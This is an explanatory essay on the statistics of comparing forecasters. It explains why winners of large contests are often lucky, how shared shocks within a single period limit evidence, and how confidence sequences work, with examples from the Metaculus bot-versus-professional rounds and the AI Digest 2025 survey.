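Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Suppose the coin contest has four periods, each with its own hidden coin and many flips. A forecaster who always says 2/3 outscores the honest one by 0.057 per flip when the hidden coin lands heads and trails by 0.174 when it lands tails. The gains from three periods are slightly smaller than the loss from one, so this forecaster beats the honest one only if all four hidden coins land heads, which has a probability of 1/16.

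This works well for comparing two forecasters chosen in advance, but less well for finding the best of a large field. Four coin flips have sixteen possible outcomes, so if sixteen forecasters each predict a different one with certainty, one of them will always get all four flips right and outscore a forecaster who honestly gives each flip a 50% chance of heads.

The forecasts must also come from different dates. Paleka and colleagues point out that changing only the resolution dates is not enough, because the same unknown could still affect both sets of forecasts. For example, the announcement of o3 in December 2024 would affect forecasts made that November for both the end of 2025 and the end of 2026. The persuasion tournament's questions for 2030 have a similar problem, since the forecasts date from 2022, before ChatGPT.

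AI forecasters are especially hard to test over several separate periods. A language model's training data may contain the answers to questions that resolved before the data ends, so researchers can test the model only on later questions. Paleka and colleagues show that the time available for such tests is shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after the end of their training data and replace them faster. Many models will be obsolete before they have a record from a second period.

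### Why the winner is often not the best forecaster

Even when questions are independent, the best forecaster often does not win. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2021) simulated contests with 300 forecasters and 100 independent yes/no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each forecaster had a typical error, from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst, and each forecast was randomly too high or too low by that amount.

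In one-on-one comparisons, a forecaster who was typically 10 points off had a 92% chance of beating one who was typically 20 points off. But the winner of the whole contest was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate of the 300 forecasters, and the very best forecasters never won.

The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same scores. Less accurate forecasters differ from one another, and in a large field some will have made most of their errors in the direction that the outcomes happened to go.

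Aldous gives an example in which all 100 events have a 50% chance. A perfect forecaster gets a total Brier score of exactly 25 (lower is better). A forecaster who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With five such rivals, there is about an even chance that at least one will. Someone who says 30% or 70% has an expected score of 29, but with 300 contestants the winning score is likely to be around 23.

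The effect was weaker in simulations where even the best forecaster was 5, 10 or 15 points off. The winners came from nearer the top, though still less often from the very top than one might guess. These simulations are probably more relevant here, since nobody forecasts AI with near-perfect accuracy.

Aldous's model also assumes that forecasters make independent errors, but he notes that real contestants see the same evidence and so tend to be wrong in the same direction. In another simulation, half of the contestants always erred on the high side and half on the low side. The most accurate forecasters tended to win when about as many events happened as expected, and biased ones often won when the total was unusually high or low. Unusual totals were rare because the questions were independent, but they become common when a shared shock affects many questions.

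Winning is better evidence of skill if the forecaster keeps doing well in later periods. Aldous mentions earlier research in which people selected for doing well in one year's tournament remained highly accurate on hundreds of questions over the next two years. Those later years were a fair test because the researchers had chosen the group beforehand.

The Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and AI systems, has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a round in which humans took the top two places and an AI system came third, and concludes that humans and AI were probably about equal. AFP later reported that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026. A change in the top places over so few questions is weak evidence that AI systems were improving, although it fits with other signs of improvement.

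### Picking winners from a large field

If a hundred equally good forecasters answer the same questions, the top scorer will probably still finish well ahead of the average. With 64 questions and a paired standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of each forecaster's lead over the average is 0.019. The luckiest of the hundred will typically lead by 2.5 standard errors, or 0.047, and that forecaster's expected lead in the next period is zero.

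The usual correction for multiple comparisons divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 274 bots, the number in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a bot would need a lead of about 3.7 standard errors instead of 2. The correction adjusts only for the number of comparisons, so if the standard error doesn't account for a shock shared across questions, a forecaster whose forecasts leaned in the direction of that shock can still pass the stricter threshold.

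*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench, compares 527 forecasters with the prediction-market prices they were shown. The analysis found that 442 forecasters did worse than the market price and none demonstrably did better. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the market, about 26 would have appeared to beat it in a one-sided test at the 5% level, so a few apparent winners would be weak evidence that any forecaster was better than the market.

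Metaculus chooses the top bots on one set of questions and tests them on another, so a bot that was lucky on the first set has no reason to be lucky on the second. *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* explains that Metaculus paid ten professional forecasters to answer 100 questions and gave the bots more than 300 so that it could rank the bots more precisely. In spring 2026, according to Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, Metaculus ranked the bots on 198 questions that the professionals had not answered, put the top ten on a team, and compared the team with the professionals on 99 other questions.

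This removes the luck of individual questions but not the luck of the period. Both sets of questions came from the same months, so a bot that happened to lean the right way on a shock affecting both sets would be more likely to make the team and would then benefit from that shock again. The professionals qualified on their records from earlier questions, so the bots may have had a small advantage. Choosing the bot team from the previous season would avoid this, but many bots change their models between seasons.

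Fixing the size of the team beforehand matters too. In the spring, a team of four bots would have scored slightly better than the team of ten, but Metaculus could know that only after seeing the results. For the fourth quarter of 2024, Metaculus had chosen the team's size based on performance on the bot-only questions. This method produced a team of one bot, after producing a team of nine the quarter before.

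### Checking scores as questions resolve

Questions about AI resolve a few at a time, and people check the scores along the way. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a single check scheduled in advance. Suppose two forecasters are equally good, and an analyst tests the difference between their scores after every tenth question, up to a hundred, and announces a winner at the first significant result. The chance of wrongly announcing a winner is about 19%, not 5%. With a hundred equally spaced checks, it is about 37%.

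A *confidence sequence* solves this problem by giving an interval after each outcome, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Anyone can check the intervals as often as they like and stop for any reason, including that the result looks good.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* develops confidence sequences for the difference between two forecasters' scores. They require no assumptions about how the forecasts or outcomes arose, and they are narrower when the differences vary less. The main results apply to any bounded score, such as the Brier score, but unbounded scores, such as the log score, need a different method. A related test checks whether one forecaster is better on average, a weaker condition than being better on every question. The paper applies the methods to baseball and weather forecasters.

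For normally distributed differences with a known standard deviation, a standard confidence sequence is about one and a half times as wide as an ordinary confidence interval at the number of questions for which the analyst has optimized it. Showing the same lead therefore takes more than twice as many questions.

Confidence sequences do not correct for shared shocks. If one release resolves twenty questions, treating them as twenty steps would exaggerate the evidence. A cautious analyst would add up their scores and count them as one step. Confidence sequences also estimate the average score difference between forecasters over the events so far, which can change when AI progress speeds up or slows down.

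### Splitting the variance between periods and questions

Let δ be one forecaster's average lead over another across all the kinds of periods that might occur. The lead on question i in period t is

lead = δ + Pₜ + eₜᵢ

Pₜ is the effect of the period, such as a fast year that helps the more bullish forecaster, and is the same for every question in that period. eₜᵢ is the luck on a single question. Let τ be the standard deviation of the period effects and σ that of the question luck, and assume that all of these are independent. With T periods of m questions each, the period effects average out over T and the question luck averages out over all Tm questions, so

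variance of the average lead = τ²/T + σ²/(Tm)

Take τ = 0.02 and σ = 0.15.

| Periods | Questions in each | Total questions | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.0175 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.016 |

A hundred questions spread over five periods give a more precise comparison of forecasters than ten thousand questions from one period. With n questions in a period, the variance from individual questions (σ²/n) equals the variance shared by the whole period (τ²) when n = σ²/τ² ≈ 56. Beyond that, adding a new period improves precision much more than adding questions to the same one.

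The correlation behind this, τ²/(τ² + σ²), is about 0.017. An analyst could easily dismiss that as zero, but it limits the effective sample size of one period to about 57 questions.

A τ of 0.02 is plausible for two forecasters who lean differently about AI. In the earlier example, where one forecaster said 20% and the other 25% on every question, a one-standard-deviation change in the pace of AI moved the lead by about 0.016. If two forecasters lean equally, τ is close to zero and one period may be enough to compare them.

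### Why one period cannot reveal τ

Suppose A leads B by an average of 0.03 on 10,000 questions from one year. The ordinary standard error is 0.15/√10,000 = 0.0015, so the lead looks like twenty standard errors. A may be better by 0.03 in every year, or by 0.01 in a typical year, with this year's events adding 0.02. The scores would look the same either way, because a period effect shifts the lead on every question equally. If τ, the standard deviation of the period effect, is 0.02, the lead is only about 1.5 standard errors.

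With several periods, the analyst can estimate τ² by subtracting σ²/m, the variance that question luck alone would produce, from the variance of the periods' average leads. The estimate is rough. With five periods, the standard deviation of the average leads is typically off by about 35%.

With only one period, the analyst can still roughly estimate τ from the forecasts by measuring how differently the two forecasters lean and assuming a latent correlation between outcomes. The estimate depends on the assumed correlation.

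The formula also assumes that periods are independent and that the forecasters stay the same. But a trend that lasts for years makes periods correlated, and human forecasters learn from their mistakes. An AI forecaster may be a different model each season, so a change in its score could reflect a change in skill or luck.

Automated question writing increases the number of questions (m) but not the number of periods (T). Bosse and colleagues generated all 1,499 of their questions between September 27 and October 2, 2025, and all were due by the end of December. They included 121 questions about Gaza diplomacy and 61 about Iran's nuclear program. In a check of random pairs within each topic, only 2% were very similar, but differently worded questions can still depend on the same negotiations.

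The two best models in that study, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, were 0.015 apart, a clear difference if question luck is the only source of error. With a τ of 0.02, the gap would be less than one standard error. The real τ for this pair is probably smaller, since both models worked from the same research and the questions covered many subjects. Still, a test in a different quarter would be more informative than another 1,499 questions from the same one.

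### The AI Digest survey: one year

The AI Digest survey for 2025 is an example of a comparison within a single period. According to Epoch AI, the 421 respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Nearly three-quarters had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less.

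| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

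The median forecast was close on most of the benchmarks. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast combined answers from before and after the o3 announcement, and neither group was as accurate on its own.

Revenue was the biggest miss, partly because the $4.7 billion starting point relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

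Revenue grew faster than expected, while public concern about AI grew much more slowly than expected. A single hidden variable for the pace of AI can't explain all the errors in the table.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave more aggressive benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.39). Those who expected it later did slightly better, averaging +0.059 against −0.014 on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2.

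That p-value comes from treating the respondents as the sample, so it measures how much the gap might change if different people had taken the survey. It does not measure how much the gap might change in a different year, because both groups forecast the same five benchmark results. In 2025, some results were higher than expected and others lower, so predicting fast progress helped on some questions and hurt on others. In a year when every result differed from expectations in the same direction, one group could have scored much better than the other.

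The accurate benchmark forecasts don't show that human-level AI is on track for 2030, the median respondent's date, because people with earlier and later dates were about equally accurate. AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, noted that the forecasts would "naively" suggest that it is. Epoch AI adds that someone may expect human-level AI later because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, and could still agree with everyone else about the benchmark scores.

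The survey's 80% ranges look well calibrated when pooled, since 77% of the 906 contained the answer. Treating the ranges as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points. But the share varied by question, from 57.7% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. Treating the seven questions as the sample gives a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval from about 67% to 87%. That interval still leaves out variation between years, because the data cover only one.

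The leaderboard also shows how much the date of a forecast matters. Daniel Kokotajlo of AI Futures Project finished 41st of 413, but 8th among the 138 who forecast before o3. Two colleagues placed 10th and 16th. AI Futures Project listed only staff who agreed to be named beside their forecasts, so these three ranks are a selected sample.

### Todd's review and a forecast that was too fast

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everybody had underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, many readers accused him of believing the companies' hype, but his own forecasts were also too low.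 He expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% at the end of 2026, but it was already 40.7% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

The large misses are good evidence that these forecasts were too low for this period. The ranking of the groups is weaker evidence about skill. The groups that expected the least progress scored worst and those that expected more scored better, which would happen in any fast period even if no group had special insight. An 18-month slowdown could have reversed the ranking.

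The same is true of Todd's rule of thumb, which is to assume that whatever company leaders expect in six months will take six to 18 months. He derived it from the period it describes, so the next period will be its first real test.

Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario that AI Futures Project published in 2025, described very rapid progress and included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on these was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. In July, with more data, their preliminary estimate was about 75%. Actual progress was faster than most forecasters expected but slower than the scenario described.

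The February figure depended on how Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions. Averages across categories, which they preferred, ranged from 58% to 66%, while counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. All of these estimates again cover the same period, so they share whatever was unusual about it.

Todd's 18 months also overlap with the year the AI Digest survey covered, so the two results can't count as independent periods, even though the forecasters differ. The Metaculus crowd that expected too much in 2021 and the forecasters who missed language-model benchmarks in 2022 and 2023 provide earlier periods. But each record has different people and questions, so we can't use the variation between them to estimate τ for any pair of forecasters.

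### Professionals against bots, round by round

Metaculus has a better series for this purpose, since it has compared professional forecasters with a team of the best bots in six rounds. The questions cover all kinds of subjects, including elections, sports, gasoline prices and the weather, and AI is only one category. The results therefore show how well bots forecast in general, but they are weak evidence about whether bots or professionals are better at forecasting AI.

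The score on a yes/no question is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. A score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −1 means about 1% less.

| Round | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
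| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last round, and the interval in the table is the one that this p-value implies.

The professionals' lead over the bots differed by only 2.4 points between Q3 and Q4 2024, and the standard error of that difference was about 7. There was therefore no real evidence that the bots had caught up, even though the lead was statistically significant in Q3 but not in Q4.

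The first four rounds allow a rough estimate of the period effect. Their average is −14.5, and the variance between them is about 27. Judging by their intervals, question luck alone would produce a variance of about 25. The remainder puts τ, the standard deviation of the period effect, at around 1.5 points. But with only four rounds, the data are consistent with any τ from zero to about 19 points, and 19 points is more than the professionals' average lead.

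The lead in those rounds is still statistically significant if each round counts as a single observation, with a 95% interval for the average of about −23 to −6. This calculation does not need a separate estimate of τ, because the variation between rounds already includes it.

Some of the variation between rounds comes from changes in the questions and the bots, not from luck. The 2024 rounds had only yes/no questions, while the 2025 rounds added numeric and multiple-choice ones. Metaculus notes that the professionals tended to lead by more on the added types, which may partly explain their bigger lead in 2025. The bots also used newer models each time. A τ estimated from these rounds therefore combines the effects of events, question types and skill.

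The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 was 18.8 points, or about four standard errors if only question luck matters. If τ were 5 points, the improvement would still be about 2.2 standard errors. The next round gave nearly the same result, and Wilson found no significant change between the two 2026 rounds (p = 0.784), so a lucky spring is a less likely explanation.

The intervals are more useful than these p-values. If there were no period effect, the two 2026 rounds combined would average about −1.0, with a 95% interval from −4.1 to 2.1. That would rule out a professional lead as large as the one in the first four rounds, but not a small lead for either side. If τ were 3 points, the interval would widen to about −6 to 4.

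The spring interval was much narrower than the earlier ones, although the number of questions was about the same. This is probably because the two teams' forecasts had become more similar, which reduces the effect of luck on the difference between their scores. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions that spring, but the bots had larger margins on many of the questions where they did better.

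The individual leaderboards were less clear. Professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in the summer. The ten best bots in the spring had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so their order was mostly uncertain.

In Q4 2024, the bot team was a single bot, and its results show how a tendency to give lower probabilities than the professionals can affect a whole comparison. On its five worst questions relative to the professionals, it gave the event 23% or less, the professionals gave it at least 60%, and the event happened. On its five best questions, its probability was also well below the professionals', but the event did not happen. With the same forecasts, the professionals' lead would have been wider if more of those events had happened, and could have disappeared if fewer had.
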